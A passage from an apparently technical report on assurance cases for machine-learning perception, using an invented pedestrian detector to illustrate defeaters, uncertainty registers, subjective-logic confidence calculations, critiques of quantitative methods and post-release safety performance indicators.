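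Writers of a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report with argument templates for autonomous systems, suggest trying to refute the claim with a counter-case. They also name common sources of doubt, including an incomplete case, personal bias and poor test coverage.

The search for defeaters is central to a method called Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a plain-language explanation of why the system has its claimed properties, and for reviewers to challenge that explanation systematically. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the active search is meant to reduce confirmation bias. The method also requires a thorough search, so *CoDefeater* (2024) examines whether language models can help people find defeaters they would otherwise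 overlook.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how, under Assurance 2.0, the team investigates each defeater and then either refutes it or accepts it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the safety case is incomplete and does not support its top claim. This rule prevents a developer from releasing the car before dealing with the question about yellow rainwear. It also creates a temptation to call a doubt residual because the release date is near.

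Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a register that could help to resist this temptation. They designed it for gaps in a decision-maker's own understanding. Each entry records how well the person understands something and, separately, whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, the person notes the gap and moves on. If it does, the person has to close the gap, justify relying on someone else's judgement, or not make the decision. A safety case can likewise record whether the decision depends on resolving each residual doubt. The cause of one late detection in heavy fog may not matter if the car never operates in fog, but performance on yellow rainwear matters if the car will operate in rain.

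The register comes with a procedure under which a decision-maker who feels uneasy about a case investigates, and if the unease persists, it becomes a defeater. This rule would have helped the junior engineer in the safety meeting. Barrett and colleagues also list warning signs of a case that looks consistent because its authors suppressed something. For example, the authors may acknowledge a doubt in one place but ignore it in the overall conclusion, or the case may be consistent only because they narrowed the boundary of the system. The method is still untested in practice. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios but did not try out the tests they had devised for decision-makers.

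A refuted defeater also needs a record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form with fields for the rationale, the underlying assumption and the severity. It describes the rationale as especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the reasoning. For example, the developer might dismiss the doubt about labels because two people labelled every recording independently. A reviewer who learns that the second person only checked the first person's work can then reopen the doubt. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Twenty trivial doubts with easy answers could make a case look well tested even though the serious one is missing.

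### Three model entries

To build their taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues searched two decades of publications and found only six safety arguments with recorded defeaters, in ten papers. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, problems of context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, deliberate attacks and uncertainty. The uncertainty category contains epistemic, aleatory and ontological defeaters, which match the three kinds of uncertainty described earlier. For an aleatory defeater, they recommend measuring the variation and allowing a larger safety margin.

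The categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. Their closest parallel to yellow rainwear is a wind-prediction model whose training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings. They class this as invalid evidence, though it is just as much a gap in knowledge. Their example of an epistemic defeater, that spurious sensor data cause a drone to miss obstacles, does not identify what is unknown or how to find out. The category therefore matters less than the details. An entry in a safety case should at least state the claim, the reason for doubt, what would reduce the doubt and what doubt would remain. The following three entries do this for the invented detector.

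| Epistemic entry | |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reports at least 99% of people in yellow rainwear in time for the car to brake. |
| Reason for doubt | None of the 10,000 test encounters shows such a person. A search of the training images found none either, with a tool that finds about 80% of planted examples. The training images contain many yellow signs. |
| What would reduce it | 300 staged crossings with varied garments, lighting and backgrounds. If the detector misses nobody, its miss rate in such crossings is at most 1% at 95% confidence. |
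| What remains | Conditions that nobody staged, and any change in performance after retraining. |
| Status | Open. The developer will not release the car for use in rain until the crossings are complete. |

Whether 99% is enough depends on how common yellow rainwear is. If it appears in one encounter in 20,000, a miss rate of 1% would account for only 0.5% of the misses that the overall criterion of 99.99% allows. In the rainy city, where it appears in 0.5% of encounters, the same miss rate would account for half of them. The developer should therefore add the estimated share and its source to the entry. If the company sells the car for dry weather only, something must prevent it from operating in the rain. Otherwise, the restriction only narrows the stated boundary.

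| Aleatory entry | |
|---|---|
| Claim | On unlit roads, the detector first reports an adult in dark clothes from at least 30 metres away in at least 98% of encounters. |
| Reason for doubt | In 500 staged crossings, each by a different adult, the distance varied between 28 and 46 metres. It was below 30 metres four times. Height, clothing, weather and walking speed do not explain which four. |
| What would reduce it | More sensitive cameras, stronger headlights or a lower speed. Further crossings would only make the estimated rate more precise. |
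| What remains | A short detection distance in about 0.8% of encounters, and at most 1.8% at 95% confidence. |
| Status | Accepted as residual. From 50 km/h, the highest speed allowed on these roads at night, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. |

This doubt is acceptable because of the margin between 28 and 21 metres. If the company later raised the permitted speed to 70 km/h, the developer would have to reopen the entry, because the car would need about 37 metres under the same assumptions of a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². The list of explanations the developer tried also matters, because somebody may later find one that is missing from it. If it turns out that all four people wore the same kind of fabric, for example, the variation was partly epistemic.

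| Ontological entry | |
|---|---|
| Claim | The list of circumstances used to choose the test encounters includes everything that makes a dangerous miss much more likely. |
| Reason for doubt | In March an assessor noticed that the list left out clothing, which three internal reviews had overlooked. The same team wrote the rest of the list, based on drives in one region. |
| What would reduce it | Reviews by road workers, school crossing guards and engineers who have tested other detectors. Street footage from two other regions, described by people who have not seen the list. |
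| What remains | Circumstances that none of these people recognise. The developer has no basis for giving them a probability. |
| Status | Open until the reviews are complete, then residual. The radar can brake without the camera, which limits the harm from circumstances that affect only the camera. A miss that the list does not explain reopens the entry. |

### "Edge cases are rare"

If a developer replaced all three entries with the sentence "edge cases are rare", no survey or test could contradict it, because it leaves out which cases are meant, how rare they are and on which roads. It also leaves out how the detector performs in those cases. Many readers would still find nothing wrong with it. Koopman's definition doesn't require an edge case to be rare.

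The developer could instead write that 50 of 10,000 pedestrians in a street survey wore yellow rainwear, and that nobody has tested the detector on people dressed this way. An assessor can check the survey, ask where it took place and work out how many pedestrians the detector would miss if it failed on half of those in yellow rainwear.

Precise sentences can also mislead. "The detector has never missed a pedestrian in yellow rainwear" is true of the invented test, because the test included no such pedestrian. Gohar and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the fallacy of "arguing from ignorance", and their example is calling a battery healthy because it has not had a fault before. They also list "pseudo-precision", as when someone declares a drone safe to fly because the forecast predicts gusts of 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18, although no forecast is that accurate. A safety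 case that gives a miss rate of 0.0097% against a limit of 0.01% should be checked for the same fallacy.

### What SMIRK's assumptions cover

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the published safety case for the emergency braking system SMIRK, deals with part of this problem by limiting its scope. It assumes that there is no surrounding traffic, so it clearly does not cover a pedestrian who walks out between moving cars. The assumptions do not indicate how well SMIRK would detect that pedestrian, which is acceptable for a demonstration. Anyone who wanted to use SMIRK on public roads would have to turn each assumption into a claim and find evidence for it.

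The doubts in Burton and Herd's table apply to any check for unfamiliar images, including the one in SMIRK. SMIRK's check may miss some people who fall within the stated conditions but look unlike anyone in the training images. Neither the scope nor the check protects these people, so an assessor should look for separate tests that include them.

A safety case that relies on a check like this should also state what the car does after rejecting an image. If the car ignores the image, the check does not protect a person in an unfamiliar coat, even when it correctly rejects the image. If the car brakes, every false alarm risks a rear-end collision.

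### When an ontological defeater says nothing

Critics can object that an ontological defeater fits any claim, and the example in the taxonomy supports them. Gohar and colleagues write that a drone detects obstacles accurately unless "an unforeseen phenomenon causes the system to misidentify obstacles". This is equally true of good and bad obstacle detectors. No evidence could refute this defeater, so under Assurance 2.0 every team would have to accept it as a residual doubt, and an assessor comparing two safety cases would find the same sentence in both.

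The objection succeeds against that wording. It is much weaker against the entry about the list of circumstances, because that entry gives a reason to suspect this particular list and can change with evidence. If three groups of outsiders review the list in turn and find six, then two, then no missing circumstances, the developer has some reason to think that few obvious ones remain. If the third group instead finds another six, the list is probably far from complete. Some doubt remains in both cases, but an assessor can treat them differently.

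The doubt is also stronger for some systems than for others. Burton and Herd mention an earlier safety argument for a simple learned function, which Burton and other colleagues could make convincing because they could determine the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. With a camera on a town street, there is far more that a safety argument could fail to list. Where the environment, the task and the system's behaviour are all highly uncertain, Burton and Herd do not think a convincing safety argument is conceivable with current methods. On that view, differences in ontological uncertainty can be a reason to reject one safety case and accept another.

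It is better to attach an ontological defeater once, to the claim that the list of circumstances is complete, and to refer to it wherever the argument depends on that list. Otherwise, a determined critic could attach a specific-sounding one to every goal in the diagram and leave the assessor with too many entries to review. An assessor can also send back any entry that would be just as true in the safety case for a lift door, such as "something unforeseen may happen", and keep specific ones such as "three internal reviews overlooked clothing".

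## Putting numbers on the assessor's doubt

A safety case can contain dozens of doubts, and whoever decides on release must judge them together. The simplest method is to count them. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes an approach by Goodenough and colleagues in which settling three of a claim's five defeaters gives a confidence of 3/5. This is not a probability of 60%, and it doesn't reflect how serious the remaining two defeaters are. The score would be the same whether they concerned an outdated document or every pedestrian in yellow rainwear. Other methods try to express how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how much the assessor doesn't know.

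### Known to be 50%, or no idea

Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability that the detector will report the next person in a yellow cape in time. The figure might come from 10,000 staged crossings, half of which ended in a miss. Or the assessor might have no recordings at all and choose 50% because they have no reason to favour either outcome. The developer has to repair the detector in the first case and make recordings in the second, but the probability alone does not show which is needed.

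Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, add that the problem grows as people combine probabilities. A probability does not show how somebody arrived at it, so readers cannot tell from the top claim's probability how strong the knowledge behind it is.

Dempster–Shafer theory deals with this by letting people assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain it with a signal light that noisy sensors cannot read clearly. An observer might assign a "belief mass" of 0.5 to red, 0.1 to green, 0.2 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any of the three". The belief in red is then 0.5. The plausibility of red is one minus the belief in "yellow or green", or 0.9. The gap between the two is the belief that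 could still go to red but that the observer cannot yet commit to it. Gansch and Adee's row for "car or pedestrian, undetermined" worked in the same way.

The theory also has a rule for combining sources, which multiplies their masses, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest to sum to 1. This can give strange results. Suppose two engineers investigate a missed pedestrian. One assigns 0.99 to yellow clothing and 0.01 to a dirty lens, and the other assigns 0.99 to low sun and 0.01 to a dirty lens. The rule assigns a mass of 1, meaning certainty, to the dirty lens, although both engineers thought this very unlikely.

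Herd and Burton report a reply by Audun Jøsang, the computer scientist who developed subjective logic. He argues that the rule is meant for combining constraints. If each engineer has definitely ruled out every cause they gave no mass, the lens is the only cause left and the answer is right. If the engineers merely hold different opinions, this is the wrong rule, which is why subjective logic has separate rules for different situations.

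### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An opinion in subjective logic about a proposition consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to one, together with a base rate *a*. If the assessor has seen *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty, and an assessor who wanted to be slower to commit could choose a larger number. The base rate is the probability the assessor would give without any evidence. It decides how to divide the uncertain part when somebody needs a single expected probability:

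$$P = b + a\,u$$

Every opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is. Its two parameters are *r* + 2*a* and *s* + 2(1 − *a*). A base rate of 0.5 adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The table shows three opinions with that base rate.

| Evidence about yellow capes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability | 95% interval for the success rate |
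|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 5 successes, 5 misses | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| 5,000 successes, 5,000 misses | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 50% | 49% to 51% |

### The clean record as an opinion

For the invented detector, the proposition is that it handles a given encounter safely, meaning that it reports the pedestrian in time. With 10,000 successes and no failures, belief is 10,000/10,002, or 0.9998, disbelief is zero, and uncertainty is 0.0002.

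This 99.98% applies to a different proposition from the claim that the detector meets its target, a success rate of at least 99.99%. The same beta distribution gives only a 63% probability that the detector meets the target, which matches the confidence found earlier from the clean record alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) applies subjective logic to whether measurements show that a component meets a safety requirement. A safety case has to state which of the two propositions its opinion is about.

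The base rate matters most when the record contains no failures. The expected miss rate is then (1 − *a*) times the uncertainty. A base rate of 0.5 gives an expected miss rate of about one in 10,000. If the assessor instead uses 0.9999 because the detector was designed to meet that target, the expected miss rate drops to about one in 50 million. No test of 10,000 encounters could justify such a figure. Anyone who reports an expected probability should therefore give the base rate and the reason for choosing it.

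### Discounting for doubts about the data

So far the calculation assumes that the recordings represent real encounters. An assessor who doubts this can discount the opinion. Let *t* be the assessor's belief that the recordings are representative. Under the rule that Herd and Burton take from Jøsang,

$$b' = t\,b,\qquad d' = t\,d,\qquad u' = 1 - t\,(b+d)$$

and the base rate stays the same. With *t* = 0.7, belief falls from 0.9998 to 0.70, disbelief stays at zero and uncertainty rises to 0.30. This does not mean that the detector misses 30% of pedestrians. It means that the assessor regards 30% of the case for a safe encounter as unsupported.

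Suppose the car then goes on sale and fails to detect a person in a yellow cape. Adding one failure to the count barely changes the original opinion. Belief is still 0.9997, and disbelief is only 0.0001. But the failure also suggests that the recordings left out something important. If the assessor cuts trust in them to 0.4, belief drops to 0.40 and uncertainty rises to 0.60, while disbelief remains tiny at 0.00004.

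The dangerous miss produces almost no disbelief because the proposition covers all encounters, and one miss is not evidence that the detector fails in most of them. For the narrower proposition "the detector handles a given encounter with a person in yellow rainwear safely", the only recorded encounter is a failure, so belief is zero, disbelief is 0.33 and uncertainty is 0.67. The assessor should record both opinions, because the first alone would make the problem look like a lack of data.

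The assessor judges whether trust should fall to 0.4 or 0.6, because subjective logic has no rule for choosing between them. The prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference is a similar judgement.

The choice of discount rule also affects the result. Herd and Burton use a version that gives the same result whether the missing 0.3 of trust is distrust or uncertainty. Jøsang's 2016 book discounts by the expected trust, which includes a share of the uncertainty. If the whole 0.3 is uncertainty and its base rate is 0.5, the expected trust is 0.85, so the discounted belief is 0.85 and the uncertainty only 0.15. If the whole 0.3 is distrust, both versions give a belief of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.30. A third version turns distrust into disbelief, which might suit a source that usually reports the opposite of the truth, but not a set of recordings that contains no yellow coats.

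The discount is also much more severe than it looks. Inverting the formulas gives the number of clean encounters that would produce the same opinion without a discount.

| Trust in the recordings | Uncertainty after 10,000 clean encounters | Equivalent number of fully trusted clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 4.7 |

Even with 99% trust, 10,000 encounters count as fewer than 200. Collecting more would hardly help, because uncertainty can never fall below 1 − *t*. This discount is reasonable if the recordings may be worthless as a guide to the road, but too severe if the assessor only suspects that they contain slightly too few wet days.

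### Herd and Burton's traffic signs

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises traffic signs. They imagined it as part of a car that drives itself on motorways and has to return control to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign could be dangerous. They trained the network on a German collection of sign images and tested it on 480 pictures of construction signs, of which it recognised 470 (98%).

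They then asked how far to trust that figure. The opinion based on 470 successes and ten failures has a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%, so they suggested using the lower end, 95.6%. They then discounted the opinion for calibration, meaning how well the network's scores match reality. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The opinion that the network is well calibrated had a belief of 0.995. The discount raised the first opinion's uncertainty from 0.004 to 0.01 and lowered the bottom of its interval to 94%.

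The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration opinion, but its own formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. Correcting this still leaves the lower end at roughly 94%. More seriously, the ten missed signs count twice. They lower the success rate, and their squared errors also reduce trust in that rate.

The last discount was for data coverage, the share of the listed combinations of conditions that appear in the data set. Herd and Burton tried a range of values for this rather than measuring it. At 99% coverage the lower end of the interval fell to 91%, and at 90% coverage it fell to 70%. Their example list has seven conditions, including rain and reflections on the road, but not clothing. Pedestrian recordings could therefore cover every listed combination without showing anyone in a yellow coat.

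Herd and Burton conclude that single figures tend to overestimate performance and that a safety argument should assume at most 94% here. Using the lower end of the intervals is cautious, but the experiment does not show that the true rate is lower than the measured one. The intervals extend above 98% as well as below it, and nobody compared them with the network's performance on real motorways.

Herd and Burton acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how well these distributions capture the statistical uncertainty. In the pedestrian example, suppose trust of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the recordings represent the road and a 30% chance that they are no guide at all. Then there is about a 70% chance that the detector handles at least 99.9% of encounters safely. Under the beta distribution for the discounted opinion, that chance is under 1%, because discounting reduces the record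 to the equivalent of fewer than five encounters. An assessor can use the discounted opinion to show where the doubt lies, but should not report its interval as though it came from an ordinary statistical test.

### A safety contract with one half unsupported

Discounting is not the only way to include an assumption. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, treat a safety case as a contract: if the assumptions hold, the system gives certain guarantees. The assessor forms one opinion about whether the assumptions hold and one about whether the system is safe if they do. A further opinion covers whether the system would still be safe if they did not. A rule called conditional deduction combines the three. For ordinary probabilities, it would be

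$$P(\text{safe}) = P(A)\,P(\text{safe}\mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(\text{safe}\mid \text{not }A)$$

where *A* means that the assumptions hold.

They use the construction signs again, this time with 500 recognised and ten missed. They assume that the camera works properly and that the weather stays within the specification. Nobody measured whether these assumptions hold, so they convert the verbal judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into an opinion. They also assume they have no information about whether the car could detect a violated assumption and switch the function off.

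| Proposition | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The system is safe if they hold | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.964 |
| The system is safe if they do not hold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| The system meets its safety requirements | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

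The published result in the bottom row is 0.98, but putting the expected probabilities from the other rows into the formula gives 0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.50, or about 0.94. The difference comes from the base rate. To get 0.98 from a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.092, the base rate has to be about 0.98, not 0.5.

Jøsang's standard rule for deduction would produce this value. It derives the base rate of the conclusion from the two conditional opinions, and where one of them contains no information, the other determines the result. The system's expected safety is then the same with a broken camera as with a working one, so the expected probability would stay at 0.98 whatever the assessor thought about the camera. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be 0.94, and the lower end of the interval would fall from 0.896 to about 0.80.

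An assessor who looked only at the expected probability would therefore see no effect from the missing evidence, although the uncertainty of 0.092 does reflect it. For the pedestrian detector, the missing evidence might be about whether the radar can trigger braking for someone the camera has missed. The safety case should show the opinion about the radar separately, since a reader could not recover it from the final figure.

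### Opinions for a whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to an entire diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion, and each link gets a rule. If a claim needs all its subclaims, as when the car must both detect a pedestrian and brake in time, the rule works like "and". If one subclaim is enough, as when either the camera or the radar can trigger the brakes, it works like "or". If several pieces of evidence support the same claim, a "fusion" rule pools them.

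Every step also needs two conditional opinions, one about the conclusion if its support holds and one if it does not. The assessor uses these to rate the inference separately from the evidence. In a small example with three pieces of evidence, Herd and colleagues gave each inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim had a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With less convincing evidence, it had a belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. With no information about the evidence, the uncertainty was 1.

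The fusion rule assumes independent evidence, but Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate this assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same data set. If two laboratories ran the detector on the same 10,000 recordings, fusion would count the results as 20,000 encounters and halve the uncertainty without any new test data. Another rule averages the opinions when the evidence is dependent, but someone has to notice the dependence before choosing that rule.

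Their example also contains a goal with no evidence. A fusion step combines it with a supported goal, and it has no effect on the result, because fusion treats it as additional support that has not yet arrived. This would be harmless for an optional third test campaign. If the empty goal represented the crossings in yellow rainwear, the diagram would show a gap that the final number did not reflect. The author would have to use the "and" rule there, which lowers belief in the parent claim when a subclaim has no support.

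### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016) had raised this sort of problem before in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report also published as a journal article in 2017. They examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, including Jøsang's opinions, and one used a weighted average. Where possible, they reproduced the proposers' published example and then changed its inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the methods. Two of the others had no worked example to follow, and the example for the last was not suited to building a counterexample.

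In many of the counterexamples, strong evidence hides a gap. In one type, confidence is very low in one of about 20 subclaims and high in the rest, yet the calculation gives high confidence overall. Suppose the invented developer divides pedestrians into 20 kinds of clothing and has 99% confidence in the detector for 19 of them, but only 5% for yellow rainwear. A plain average gives 94%. If the developer splits the 19 kinds into 99, the average rises to 98%, although the detector and the evidence have not changed.

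Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example about scope, in which two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. In another counterexample, a Bayesian network makes safety depend on a complete list of hazards. Raising confidence that the list was complete from 0.01% to 99.9% raised confidence in safety only from 86.4% to 90.0%. A method with this fault would give a high result even if the assessor was almost certain that the list was incomplete.

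Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work, and found empirical assessments of only two of the twelve. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about one step on a five-point scale. The students' own answers varied by roughly as much when they judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the same judgements to set up the method and to test it, and nobody knew whether the students were right. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

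Rules that multiply confidence avoid the covering-up problem, but they give a more detailed argument a lower score than a vague one. With 20 subclaims at 99% each, the product is 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed multiplying but now recommend it only in special cases, because the resulting confidence in the top-level claim is always very low and depends little on what the argument says.

### Replies from people who use numbers

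Bloomfield and Rushby defend calculating confidence, but under Assurance 2.0 the team does so only after resolving every defeater and checking that the argument is logically sound. A subclaim with 5% confidence would fail the logical check, so averaging could never mask it. They reject Dempster–Shafer methods and Jøsang's opinions for this purpose because they think these try to judge soundness, objections and strength all at once.

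For the example of the incomplete hazard list, they replace the network with a simple product of confidence in the subclaims and confidence in the list. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. This repair is convincing. They call the example about scope contrived, because dividing a test campaign into ten parts would leave less evidence, and so less confidence, for each part. That answers the case of a single campaign, but a developer could easily have separate, equally strong evidence for each of ten kinds of ordinary clothing. The average would still rise with each kind added, even if nobody had tested yellow rainwear.

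If a team calculates confidence only after resolving its serious doubts, it cannot use the calculation to decide which doubts are serious. It still has to judge qualitatively whether the missing raincoats block the release.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that avoiding numbers can cause harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. As an example of the opposite problem, they cite the Challenger disaster, where engineers worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on estimates that understated the risk.

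Herd and his colleagues give a more modest reply in their paper on safety contracts. They accept Graydon and Holloway's point that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it calculates, and they want to build doubts about the evidence into the argument. Subjective logic keeps disbelief and uncertainty visible, which a single average does not. But an assessor can lose that advantage by reducing the opinion to one expected probability, as the base rate in their example shows.

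Diemert's dissertation, *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (2026), introduces Certus, a language for describing confidence in an argument, and responds to the doubts about trustworthiness by testing properties such as stability and sensitivity to changes in the input. These tests can reveal some of the faults that Graydon and Holloway found. They cannot show that systems with high scores have fewer accidents, which would take a long record of systems in service.

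### Effort, and what practitioners do instead

A method can also fail because nobody has time to use it. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how many decisions three methods require in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They modelled an argument as a regular tree and based its size on six published safety cases, which averaged 370 elements. The table gives their results for a tree of about 350 elements. For the average-case figures, they assumed that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five.

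| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours of work, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

These hours would be a small part of the work on a safety case. But Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition, allowing five minutes for judging each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how confidence passes through the argument. They call the results rough illustrations. Five minutes might be enough to check that somebody approved a document, but judging whether 10,000 recordings represent the road could take a street survey and several weeks. Diemert and Weber also developed Certus, the method that does best in the average case.

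They did not include subjective logic. Diemert and Weber's tree has 226 claims. Under the scheme by Herd, Kelly and colleagues, an argument of that size would need 452 conditional opinions before anyone had judged the evidence. Defaults could supply most of them, but critics object to numbers like a default belief of 0.95 in an inference that nobody has examined.

Practitioners mostly use other methods. For the 2025 study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The most common methods were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Diemert and Weber describe the extra effort as a key barrier. Herd, Kelly and colleagues likewise describe adoption as weak and say that practitioners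 need an intuitive way to translate opinions into words. The interview study covered a small group and did not test whether their methods work. Review can also fail, as it did when three internal reviews of the invented detector's list of circumstances overlooked clothing.

Hafver and colleagues offer a compromise that needs no probabilities. They label each basic claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, the interpretation uncontroversial, the source trustworthy and the method sound, or if somebody can reliably control the condition it describes. If the argument depends on a claim that remains uncertain, the top claim is uncertain too. In their example, a network found cracks in photographs as well as experts did from the same photographs. The top claim remained uncertain because the experts might have found more cracks by inspecting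 the real surface.

The invented detector would also get "uncertain", which is right until the developer stages the crossings in yellow rainwear. But the method cannot rank doubts, so it does not help a developer who can settle only one of them this year decide which to choose. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases. They warn against converting its results back into probabilities by treating 0.5 as ignorance, since that would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports.

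Opinions are better used to rank doubts than to decide whether the car passes. Suppose the assessor starts with trust of 0.7 in the recordings. Another 10,000 clean encounters from the same routes would reduce uncertainty from 0.30014 to 0.30007. A street survey and new recordings that raised trust to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.10. The survey and new recordings would also reduce uncertainty far more than the extra encounters if the assessor had started from 0.5 or 0.8, so the developer can choose them without first agreeing on the exact level of trust.

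## Revising the safety case when doubt grows

A safety case reflects what people knew when they approved it. Suppose the hypothetical developer stages the crossings with pedestrians in yellow rainwear, the detector misses nobody, and the car goes on sale. The cars will soon encounter far more pedestrians than the developer recorded, and some of those encounters may contradict part of the safety argument.

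### What should raise doubt after release

| Event | Example for the invented car | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A new triggering condition | The detector reports people late when they carry transparent umbrellas | The claim that the list of circumstances is complete |
| A broken assumption | Garages find a film of dirt in front of the camera in one car out of 50 | The assumption of a clean windscreen, and every result that depends on it |
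| A wider operating area | The company starts selling the car in a city where yellow rainwear is 100 times as common | The estimated share of yellow rainwear, and the allowance for misses based on it |
| A repair that fails | The developer retrains the detector on umbrellas, and the late detections continue | The diagnosis, and other repairs that used the same method |

The umbrellas should raise doubt even if people have always carried them. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd point out that assumptions can become invalid when the environment or the system's task changes, and also when people come to understand the same environment better. A failed repair deserves more attention than the original problem, because it shows that the developer misunderstood the cause or could not remove it.

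### From a field observation to a revised argument

Burton and Herd describe two connected loops. In the inner loop, the developer collects data, then trains, evaluates and optimises the network. A safety analysis of what causes the remaining weaknesses can lead to new requirements, different data or a changed design. If the evidence still doesn't support the requirements, the developer has to renegotiate them with the people responsible for the whole vehicle, who might relax the detector's target after adding a second sensor. The developer releases the system only after assembling an argument and checking how much confidence it deserves.

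Observations from the road start the outer loop. If they reduce uncertainty, the company may be able to lift a restriction, but only after repeating the assurance process and re-evaluating the argument. If they reveal a new triggering condition or contradict an assumption, the company may have to restrict the system or take it out of service until it can make an argument that accounts for the new knowledge.

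The safety case also needs claims about this process, including that technical measures in the car detect new weaknesses and limit their effects, and that the company has procedures for recording data, restricting or halting the system, and releasing updates safely. The developer has to show that an update improving one property does not make another unacceptably worse.

### Safety performance indicators

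UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to set in advance what should start the outer loop. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold indicates that the claim is false, as Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting low-confidence detections.

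Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that UL 4600 makes whoever writes the safety case responsible for defining "safe". The developer can therefore choose lenient thresholds, so an assessor should review them before release.

For the invented car, the developer could attach an indicator to the claim that the detector reports at least 99% of people in yellow rainwear in time. Staff collect 500 encounters with such people from the road and count the dangerous misses. Six or more violate the indicator. The probability of a violation is less than 0.1% if the detector misses 0.2% of these people, and about 93% if it misses 2%.

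The staff must not use the detector to find the 500 people, because it would leave out everyone it missed. They could instead look at the camera images of every object that the radar tracked at walking speed. To find 500 people in yellow rainwear, they would need about 100,000 encounters in a city where 0.5% of encounters involve it, or ten million where one in 20,000 does. In the meantime, they could use a leading indicator, such as how often the radar tracks a pedestrian for more than half a second before the camera reports one.

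The developer should also state in advance what it will do after a sixth miss, for example lower the car's top speed in rain within two days. If it waited until then to decide, somebody might argue that one of the misses shouldn't count because the coat was really orange.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

Herd and Heinemann use these indicators to update the subjective-logic opinions described earlier, in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty sum to one. They tried this with a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

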